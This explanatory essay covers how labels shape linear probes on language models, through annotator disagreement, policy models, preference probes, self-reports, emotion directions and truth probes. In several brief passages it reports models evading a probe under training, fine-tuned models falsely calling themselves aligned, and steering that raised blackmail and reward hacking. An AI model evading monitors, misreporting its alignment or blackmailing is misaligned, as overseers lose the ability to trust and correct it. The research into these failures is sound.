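When developers use a probe with a bad label only for monitoring, it raises false alarms or misses violations but doesn't change the model. If they train the model to lower the probe's score, the mismatch between the label and what the probe detects also affects what the model learns.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behavior. The researchers fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels. The model then wrote new answers, and training reduced

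average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β·KL

Here z(h) is the probe's score for a token's activations, and a positive score means harmful. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes changes in how the model responds to ordinary instructions. Some versions sum the first term over 16 probes.

When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the activations across its boundary without a matching change in behavior. The probe term fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how much harmful help the answers give, stayed above 0.40 on 100 test prompts. Refitting the probe after each training step made the answers much less harmful, while average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to their original level.

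Refitting the probes accounted for changes in the labeled answers' activations, but the 1,500 labels stayed the same. "Harmful" therefore meant whatever the BeaverTails labelers had marked as harmful, including answers other people might have judged differently. StrongREJECT applies a separate standard, so the improvement is not just better agreement with those labelers. But a test of harmful requests would not show whether the model had also learned to avoid harmless answers the labelers had wrongly marked as harmful.

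The objective also doesn't define a good answer. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals, but many others changed the subject, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or became garbled. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

After training, new probes could still detect the BeaverTails category, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. This suggests that a monitor for that category would still work, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the category to generate its output.

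The same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. MASK checks whether the model's answer under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. It therefore measures honesty partly against the model's own statements, and there is no equally direct way to do this for harm.

The table summarizes which concept each use calls for and what goes wrong if the probe finds another.

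| Use | Wanted concept | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that escalates | The policy's category, drawn widely | Extra computation, or a violation that no second check sees |
| Monitor that blocks by itself | The policy's category | Refused legitimate requests, or harmful help |
| Stand-in for annotators | The annotators' concept | Labels that misstate the group's view |
| Audit | The model's own variable | Differences between the model and people go unnoticed |
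| Training signal | A category the developer is willing to build in, read from activations that affect behavior | Labeling errors become habits, or the model learns to evade the probe |

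## Finding out whose judgments the labels hold

After deciding which concept a probe should find, a developer still has to check whether the training labels reflect it. The dataset's name and the written policy are weak evidence, because annotators may have misread the policy, interpreted it differently from one another or disagreed with it. The annotators' individual labels are better evidence, if someone kept them.

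### Three sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons annotators disagree about whether an AI's output is safe. The first is operational failure, where annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for example by judging the user's message when instructed to judge the model's reply. The second is policy ambiguity, where the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation. A ban on "offensive language", for example, does not settle whether someone may quote such language to teach about it. The third is value pluralism, where annotators hold different views of what is harmful.

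Operational failures require better training and quality control, and ambiguity requires a clearer policy. Where annotators' values differ, somebody has to decide whose view the labels should represent. A majority vote treats all three problems alike, but each harms a probe in a different way. If most annotators judged the user's message instead of the reply, a probe meant to detect harmful replies will learn to detect harmful requests. If the policy is ambiguous, similar texts get different labels depending on who rated them. If values differ, the probe learns the view of whichever group supplied more of the votes.

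Ambiguity and values can be hard to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it more precise has to choose between people's different ideas of those values.

### What annotators believe and what they report

A statistical version of the problem separates an annotator's belief from how reliably the annotator reports it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on attempt t as

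Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The function f turns the quantities in brackets into a probability for each possible label. The annotator's belief is μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is the annotators' shared reading of the item and δ_ij is this annotator's stable departure from it. The other quantities affect the report. β_j is the item's difficulty for everyone, ρ_i covers the annotator's lasting habits, and σ_ijt covers temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness.

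Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary annotators who each label four remarks twice as offensive or not, then review their own labels.

| Remark | First annotator | Second annotator | Later review | What explains the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not | Both stand by their labels | Different beliefs (δ) |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not | The second rejects both labels | A habit of missing sarcasm (ρ) |
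| "Oh, that's just perfect." | Offensive, not | Not, offensive | Neither stands by any label | An ambiguous remark (β) |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Not, not | Offensive, not | The second rejects the first label | A lapse (σ) |

The labels in the top two rows are identical. Asking the annotators to review their answers, unlike collecting more labels for either remark, would show whether they hold different beliefs or one of them keeps missing the tone.

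Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained each answer, and two months later the same four reviewed everyone's answers blind. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). When only answers that their own author later rejected counted, error rates varied far more between annotators than between items (1.19 and 0.05). Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects stable individual readings. Their analysis of who accepted whose answers only partly supports this. The clearest sign of a shared reading is that particular pairs of people accept each other's answers, but the variance for these pairings was 0.23, compared with 0.94 for items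 and 1.16 for reviewers, some of whom may have been stricter than others. Four annotators are also very few for estimating this kind of variation.

An easier check is to give annotators some items twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. Suppose that two annotators hold identical beliefs about a yes-or-no question and each slips independently with probability e on each answer. Each then contradicts their own earlier answer on a share 2e(1 − e) of the items, and they contradict each other at the same rate. A self-contradiction rate of 25% implies an e of about 15%, and the two would disagree on a quarter of the items despite holding the same beliefs.

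### Noise or information

The older approach to disagreement assumes that each item has one correct label, z_j, which annotators report with error. It models their answers as p(Y_ij | z_j, a_i), where a_i describes annotator i's pattern of errors, and estimates the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together. Answers from annotators who often disagree with the rest then get less weight. This makes sense for questions with right answers. On toxicity, however, it means that someone who consistently applies a minority standard is rated as unreliable.

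Some disagreement disappears when the instructions improve. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three political scientists classified texts by whether each text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After they rewrote the coding rules, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It probably helped that they had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before. But that familiarity cannot explain why most of the language models tested also agreed with the coders more under the new rules.

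Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), by contrast, argue in *Position* that datasets should preserve disagreement among annotators as an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values, even if preserving it doesn't improve a model's performance. They cite a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two collections of preferences between AI answers, and that error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of these cases.

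Majority voting can also create a concept that no annotator holds. Suppose one annotator calls a comment toxic if it contains an insult, another if it contains a threat, and a third if it contains swearing. The majority label is "toxic" when a comment contains at least two of the three. No annotator applied this rule, but a probe trained on the majority labels would have to find it.

There is some evidence that language models match individual annotators better than they match the majority label. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave six models example texts about morality or emotion with the labels shuffled, so that the answers would reflect what the models already assumed about the task. They then ranked the annotators and the majority label by how well each matched those answers. The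 majority label ranked at the 33rd percentile on average. The comparison included only five or six annotators per dataset and older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Whether to treat annotators' disagreement as noise or as information depends on the probe's purpose. Someone enforcing a policy wants to remove disagreement about what the policy says, while someone modeling public reactions wants to reproduce the disagreement in those reactions. Individual labels serve both purposes because researchers can still compute a majority label from them. Researchers can't recover the individual labels from a dataset that keeps only the majority.

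### How the question changes the concept

Annotators may apply different concepts to the same item depending on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: an office dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. In the descriptive condition, annotators who had not seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if an annotator reported at least one. In the normative condition, annotators read the code and said whether the item violated it. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labeled each item in each condition.

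The share of annotators who found a violation was usually higher in the descriptive condition than in the normative one. The two conditions differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Judging a violation therefore involves more than spotting the features. Annotators in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so knowing that a feature would count as an offense seems to have made people less likely to see it. Telling the descriptive group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

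The effect was weakest for text, the setting most relevant to probes on language models. Tests on individual items found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, a share that chance alone could produce at the 5% level. Even so, classifiers trained on the descriptive labels predicted too many violations in all four settings. Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API as an example of a system that uses descriptive labels to judge rule-breaking. A toxicity probe trained on similar labels could flag comments that the same annotators would have left up.

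Researchers can also instruct annotators to use their own judgment or to set it aside. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. "Descriptive" here means describing one's own opinion, not an item's features. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups that labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

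Pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time in the first group and 93.7% in the second, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.20 and 0.78. In the third group the figures were 72.5% and 0.15, no better than when people gave their personal opinions. This experiment suggests that giving annotators a short definition of hate speech, as a dataset's documentation may report, has little effect on which concept they apply.

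Even with detailed guidelines, it helps to know which one led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record this, which ordinary annotation leaves out. Someone building a probe could then train on each guideline's labels separately and see whether a single "harm" label had covered several unrelated rules.

### Reading a policy from the labels

Most existing datasets lack such records. Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often cannot say accurately how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues at Apple therefore infer each annotator's rule from the labels, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

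They started with a list of concepts that a text might contain. GPT-4o picked out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that software can compare their meanings, then marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual, so the list can include "mentions a weapon" but not "mentions a weapon in a harmful way". Any difference between two annotators' models should then come from how the annotators weigh the same facts.

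For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model to predict that person's labels from the concepts. One version has the same form as a linear probe,

p(unsafe | c) = sigmoid(w·c + b)

where c is a list of 483 zeros and ones, and no weight in w may be negative. A text counts as safe unless it contains enough concepts that this annotator treats as evidence of harm. The other version learns rules such as "unsafe if it contains A and B, or C and D". To compare two annotators, the researchers list the concepts or rules that appear in one model but not the other.

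The researchers validated the method on five AI annotators. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails samples about drugs, weapons and banned substances, so a probe's training targets could change a lot depending on which AI annotator is used. The weighted version predicted 73% to 82% of each AI annotator's labels on new texts, and 90% of the dataset's original labels. In a test with a known answer, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model relied on. The annotator's new label matched the policy model's in most cases, although GPT-4o sometimes just added a disclaimer.

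They then examined the human ratings in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that were each rated by many people. They count 123 raters per conversation, while the dataset's creators report 104, possibly because they kept raters whom the creators had filtered out. Some raters' models contained rules about the user's behavior, which suggests that these raters judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Other raters called a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

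The researchers compared demographic groups by fitting a model to the majority label within each group. The Millennials' model had a rule, absent from the older raters' model, against answering a false claim by being kind and changing the subject. The rule applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked about Mount Everest. College-educated raters, unlike those with a high-school education or less, objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

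For most groups, there were rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white raters, Gen Z and people with a college degree. Each of these was the largest group in its category, so the overall majority label was already similar to the group's own.

With only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of concepts, an individual rule that applies to one or two conversations may have arisen by chance. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences, and they note that the models show what annotators disagree about but not why. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes explain little of the variation in some less socially charged tasks.

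### Whether AI annotators follow the definition they receive

Language models now do much of the labeling. A developer can put the intended definition in the prompt, but the model may still apply a concept it learned in training. In an online game, "you are awful at this" may count as toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on datasets with different definitions of toxicity. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. The closer a model's explanation was to a dataset's definition, the more accurately the model tended to label that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after removing differences between datasets). Providing the definition raised average accuracy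 by only about two percentage points. Across the prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors, but only 20.8% of the errors they had made with over 90% confidence.

The definitions did affect the models' labels, however. When the researchers substituted definitions from other datasets, the models flagged fewer texts under most narrow definitions and more under most broad ones. Their reported confidence barely changed, so it can't be used to detect a wrong definition in the prompt. One substituted definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the correct one (82.6% against 82.0%). This suggests that the human annotators had not always followed the official definition either. If so, some of the models' uncorrected "errors" were faithful applications of it.

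Nakamura and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, the coders' average agreement with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on texts that divided the coders. On the task with the rewritten rules, several models came close to the human level of agreement, while two small older ones got worse.

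Capable models can follow a detailed rule about as well as careful people can, but when given only a label's name or a brief definition, they may apply their own concept instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova and colleagues' summary of their work for general readers, recommends testing several plausible definitions before labeling a large dataset. The items whose labels change between definitions are worth keeping, because they show where a probe's target depends on the wording.

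### Comparing probes trained on different groups

Once a developer has individual labels, the same activations can show how much the choice of annotators affects the probe:

1. Keep every label with the annotator's identity, the exact question and any guideline cited.
2. Divide the annotators into groups, by background, by the question they answered or by the policies inferred from their labels. If the labels determine the groups, use different texts for the next steps.
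3. Train one probe per group, with the same layer, method and number of texts.
4. Run all the probes on the same new texts and compare their scores, especially on texts that the groups labeled differently.
5. Only then compare the probes' directions.

If the probes trained on each group's labels give nearly the same scores, the choice of group made little difference on those texts. If each probe matches its own group's labels where the groups disagree, the activations contain enough information to predict both views, and there is no reason to favor either probe as the one that found the model's own concept.

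It makes sense to compare probes' scores before their directions, because probes with similar scores can have very different weights. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.998 because the second number hardly varies. Conversely, probes with weights (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their scores have a correlation of −0.92.

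Two probes for the same concept can have different directions even when people agree on what the concept means. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained probes on one image-recognition network with two labeled photo collections, ADE20K and Pascal. For 32 visual concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", the average AUC was 0.92 with one collection and 0.88 with the other, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was about 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections were responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Similarly, if groups of annotators labeled different texts, their probes could differ just as much even if the groups shared the same concept.

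Some of the difference may also be sampling error, which a split-half check can measure. The developer randomly divides one group's texts in half, trains a probe on each half and compares the two directions. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness, using difference-in-means directions computed from stories that language models wrote to illustrate each side. With eight stories per side, the directions already separated new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions computed from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and to 0.994 to 0.995 between halves of the full set of 1,000. A probe can therefore score well while its direction still depends heavily on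 which texts it was trained on. Even a stable direction may reliably capture only the labelers' concept, or in this case the concept of the models that wrote the stories.

To apply the check to two groups, A and B, train each group's probe separately on two halves of the texts. Then compare A's probe from the first half with B's from the second, and the other way round, so that the two probes never share texts and cannot look alike merely because of chance features of the same sample. If the random errors are independent, dividing this similarity by the groups' own split-half similarities gives an estimate of how similar the directions would be with unlimited data:

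corrected similarity = cos(A, B) / √(r_A · r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the cosine similarities between the two halves within each group. If cos(A, B) is 0.40 and both groups have a split-half similarity of 0.45, the corrected figure is 0.89, and most of the apparent difference was sampling error. If both have 0.99, the corrected figure is still 0.40. DICES has only 350 conversations, so it would probably give unstable directions no matter how many people rated each one.

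It also helps to split all the raters at random and train a probe on each group's labels. If these probes differ as much as the probes for Millennials and older raters do, age does not explain the difference between the Millennial and older-rater probes.

### A proposal: policy models for the probe and the model

Annotator Policy Models could also describe decisions that no annotator made, though the studies above do not test this proposal. A developer would fit one policy model to each annotator group's labels, another to the probe's yes-or-no decisions and a third to the probed model's own decisions, such as which requests it refuses. All of them would use the same list of concepts. Suppose that the policy models for the annotators and the probe both treat any mention of a weapon as evidence of harm, while the one for the probed model does so only when the text also contains instructions.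 The developer could investigate this difference by removing the instructions from some texts and seeing which decisions change.

The approximation may be too rough for this, because a policy model that mispredicts about 20% of decisions could easily miss the differences between a probe and a model that disagree on 10% of texts. The method's weights also cannot be negative, so it has trouble representing context that makes a request more acceptable, such as a fictional setting, unless the list includes the opposite as a separate concept.

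## Taking the labels from the model itself

A developer who has recorded which requests a model refuses can train a probe on those decisions without any annotators. The training rule stays the same, but the label y now comes from something the model did. Researchers have also taken labels from a model's choices between tasks, its statements about itself, the stories it writes and its answers to factual questions. Other methods need no labels and look for directions that classify a statement and its negation consistently. Labels from the model's behavior reduce the influence of the annotators' concept, but a behavior can have causes other than the judgment a researcher is looking for.

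### Choices between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on models' choices between tasks. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' questions, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

A probe needs a label for each single task, so the next step turns the choices into one number per task, its utility μ. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

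P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 69%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The fitted utilities are the ones that make the recorded choices most likely. With about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

Gilg and colleagues then gave the model each task by itself and fitted a linear probe, w·h + b, to predict the task's utility from the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.867. When they left a whole topic out of the training set, the correlation on that topic's tasks was still 0.834. For Qwen the figures were 0.943 and 0.872.

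The text of a task alone predicts some of a model's preferences, because a model that likes mathematics will tend to choose anything that looks like mathematics. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a separate text encoder. This probe did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. The earlier report also found that activations from Gemma before its chat training predicted the chat model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, although that version had made none of the choices. Some of the information such a probe uses is therefore present without the preference.

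Changing the preference while keeping the task the same is more informative. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the named subject, the shift in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the shift in how often the model chose those tasks. In a finer version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's score shifted more for the matching task than for any of the other 49.

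They also gave Gemma an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds helpful tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics, inserted a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones without the persona and 1.15 higher with it. The text-encoder probe, applied to the same conversations, scored the harmful versions lower both times, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

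The baseline's gap shrank by about two-thirds but did not flip, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the shift. The clean flip also occurred only in Gemma, at the end of a reply. The gap shrank toward zero without changing sign at the end of the reply in Qwen and at the end of the user's message in both models.

Steering provides the strongest evidence that the direction affects the model's choices. While Gemma processed a pair of tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to one task's tokens at layer 23 and subtracted it from the other's. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the activations' average length, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Steering with a random direction had no effect.

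The earlier report used a direction from layer 31 and found a shift of only about 17%, even on pairs where the model was already undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference from the later experiments, where steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, although the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32. A researcher who picked the layer by the probe's score would have missed most of the effect.

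When Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from every token, however, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, while deleting a random direction changed up to a quarter of them. Adding to the direction shifts Gemma's choices, but Gemma can evidently choose without it. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering shifted choices by only 0.06, although that pilot used just ten pairs.

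"Preference" may also be too narrow a name for what the probe found. The same probe separated true statements from false ones in Gemma, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart, although its training labels had nothing to do with truth. Steering along the probe's direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A broader concept, such as approval or willingness, would fit these results as well as a preference between tasks does.

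Labels from choices have their own weaknesses. They depend on which tasks are offered. When the researchers dropped one of the five sources of tasks and refitted everything, the new direction's cosine similarity to the original could be as low as 0.705. The labels also depend on the model making a choice. In the earlier report, researchers repeated the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, which refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, and they suspected that the refusals distorted the utilities. A harm probe would need accurate labels on those requests. Finally, choices don't reveal the model's reasons. A model may avoid one task for being harmful and another for being tedious, and both can end up with the same utility.

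### The model's preferences or a persona's

Training gives a chatbot its default character, the helpful assistant, but a prompt can replace it. To find out whose preferences the probe had learned, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's choices again under six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. They then applied the probe trained on the default assistant to each persona's activations.

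If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions should correlate with another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146, but the probe's predictions correlate with them at +0.243. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's choices, the probe's predictions matched the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The personas therefore seem to share part of a representation, whose content depends on which persona is active.

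Steering results support this. In open-ended answers, adding the direction made the evil persona more evil, from 3.14 to 4.9 on a judge's scale, but left the default assistant at the bottom of that scale. The direction also seems to track more than obedience to the persona prompt, because when the researchers steered toward a benign task, the evil persona chose it over a harmful one, against its instructions.

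The sharing is limited, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Across pairs of personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. The predictions therefore still reflect much of the training persona's preferences. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a persona with the same name and much the same description, compared with +0.24 in the later paper, so the result for the evil persona evidently depends on details of the procedure.

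Fine-tuning can also build a character into a model's weights, and the evidence on these characters conflicts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe passed the comparison for all eleven fine-tuned characters. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's utilities with a correlation of +0.05.

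Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a fixed set of preferences beneath the personas, which some people picture as masks worn by one underlying agent. Once they had accounted for the training persona and the active one, what remained in the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the assistant's. On this evidence, labels taken from a model's choices describe its preferences in a particular role. An auditor can use them to learn what the deployed assistant prefers for as long as it stays the assistant, but can learn much less from them about the preferences the same weights would produce under another persona.

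### What models say about themselves

A researcher could more simply ask a model to rate its own replies as harmful or harmless and train a probe on the ratings. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such labels.

Researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six datasets of narrow bad behavior, then asked each model 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. Another language model judged how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned models also rated themselves and chose whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fit them better.

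Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the aligned description every time. But when these three models answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

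Even the accurate self-descriptions may not come from self-knowledge. If fine-tuning makes a model act like a malicious character, the model can answer questions about itself as that character would, without access to its internal states.

Weckauff and colleagues then computed two difference-in-means directions in each model, one from answers judged harmful or harmless and the other from answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned or aligned. Probes predicted both kinds of label well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.95 for harmful behavior and above 0.9 for self-assessment from layer 8 onward. But the two directions were nearly at right angles in every model. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode their behavior and their self-assessment independently.

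The design of the experiment could have produced this result by itself. One direction came from answers to questions about society and risky behavior, and the other came from answers to questions about the model. The activations were averaged over the answers' tokens, so the self-assessment direction may mostly separate words like "misaligned" and high ratings from words like "aligned" and low ratings. Two directions built from such different texts could be nearly orthogonal even if one internal variable influenced both. Unrelated directions also have near-zero similarity by default. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014.

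The directions were also nearly orthogonal in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behavior, so orthogonality can't explain why the other models' descriptions were wrong.

A fairer comparison would use the same texts for both sets of labels. In another experiment, each model read its own answers and predicted the harmfulness score that the judge would give them. A researcher could train one probe on the judge's scores and another on the model's predictions, using the same activations, and see where the two probes differ. But the predictions may be poor labels. All six models predicted higher scores than the judge gave for their harmless answers and lower scores for their harmful ones, a pattern that any imprecise rater would show.

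### Stories the model writes

Another method has a model write examples of a concept. Anthropic researchers used it in 2026 to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a direction for each of 171 emotions from model-written stories in which a character feels the emotion but the story never names it. The directions varied most along an axis that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The next axis correlated at 0.66 with arousal, or how intense it is. Steering along the directions changed Claude's preferences and raised its rates of blackmail and of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and repeats it on open models.

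For the replication, two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion, and both models read both collections. The researchers averaged the activations over an emotion's stories to get a vector u_e. This average also reflects features that any story has, so they subtracted the part that lies along the directions in which neutral stories vary:

v_e = u_e − Σ_k (u_e·p_k) p_k

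The vectors p_k are the main axes of variation among 40 neutral stories, with enough of them to cover half of that variation. The researchers then found the axis along which the 171 vectors v_e differ most and compared each emotion's position on it with human ratings of the word for that emotion.

At the best layer, that axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 to 0.83 in all four combinations of reader and writer. Changing the writer changed the peak correlation by only about 0.04 in either model. The direction of the axis was much less stable. Gemma's stories gave cleaner valence directions in both models. When Apertus read its own stories, the directions from different layers had cosine similarities of at most 0.49 in absolute value, and van der Ben and colleagues suspect that these directions were noise. Arousal depended even more on the writer, with correlations reaching at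 most 0.21 for Apertus's stories and 0.45 for Gemma's.

Small samples may explain some of the instability. Each emotion here had only nine stories, and Scherbakov and colleagues' directions also changed a lot from one small set of stories to another.

This method labels a story as fearful if a model wrote it when asked for fear. The labels therefore come from the model that wrote the stories, which is the model under study only when a model reads its own stories. Even then, the model learned to write about fear from people, so the labels still indirectly reflect the human concept. A high correlation with human ratings confirms that the model's concept is similar to the human one, but it can't show where they differ.

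Representing a character's fear is also different from having a state that influences the model's own behavior. The steering results in Claude are evidence that the emotion directions influence its behavior. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer their models, so the question remains open for Apertus and Gemma.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that three or five raters had each sorted into emotions. They measured how accurately a probe could tell each pair of emotions apart in Gemma-2-9B and used these accuracies as distances to draw a map of the emotions. The map's match to human valence and arousal ratings was statistically significant in 36 of the model's 42 layers. But they trained the probes only on comments where the raters agreed and Gemma gave the same answer, which it did only about 19% of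 the time. With the disagreements removed, the experiment could not have shown a difference between the model's concepts and the raters'.

### True and false statements

A map or a reference book can supply labels for factual statements without relying on annotators' judgments. But those labels describe the world, and a model may have learned something false or nothing at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." This is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has learned nothing about where the city is. A probe trained on true and false labels would still have to classify the statement as one or the other.

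They therefore distinguish three cases for a statement φ, where K stands for everything the model learned in training and ζ and ξ are thresholds:

- True for the model: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False for the model: P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: both probabilities fall short of their thresholds

For examples of the third case, they wrote statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes with only two classes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even after the researchers gave them a way to abstain. The paper's own probe learns a separate direction for each case and uses every token instead of only the last. It classified the statements more accurately, including on topics outside its training set, and its directions for true and false were not simply opposites.

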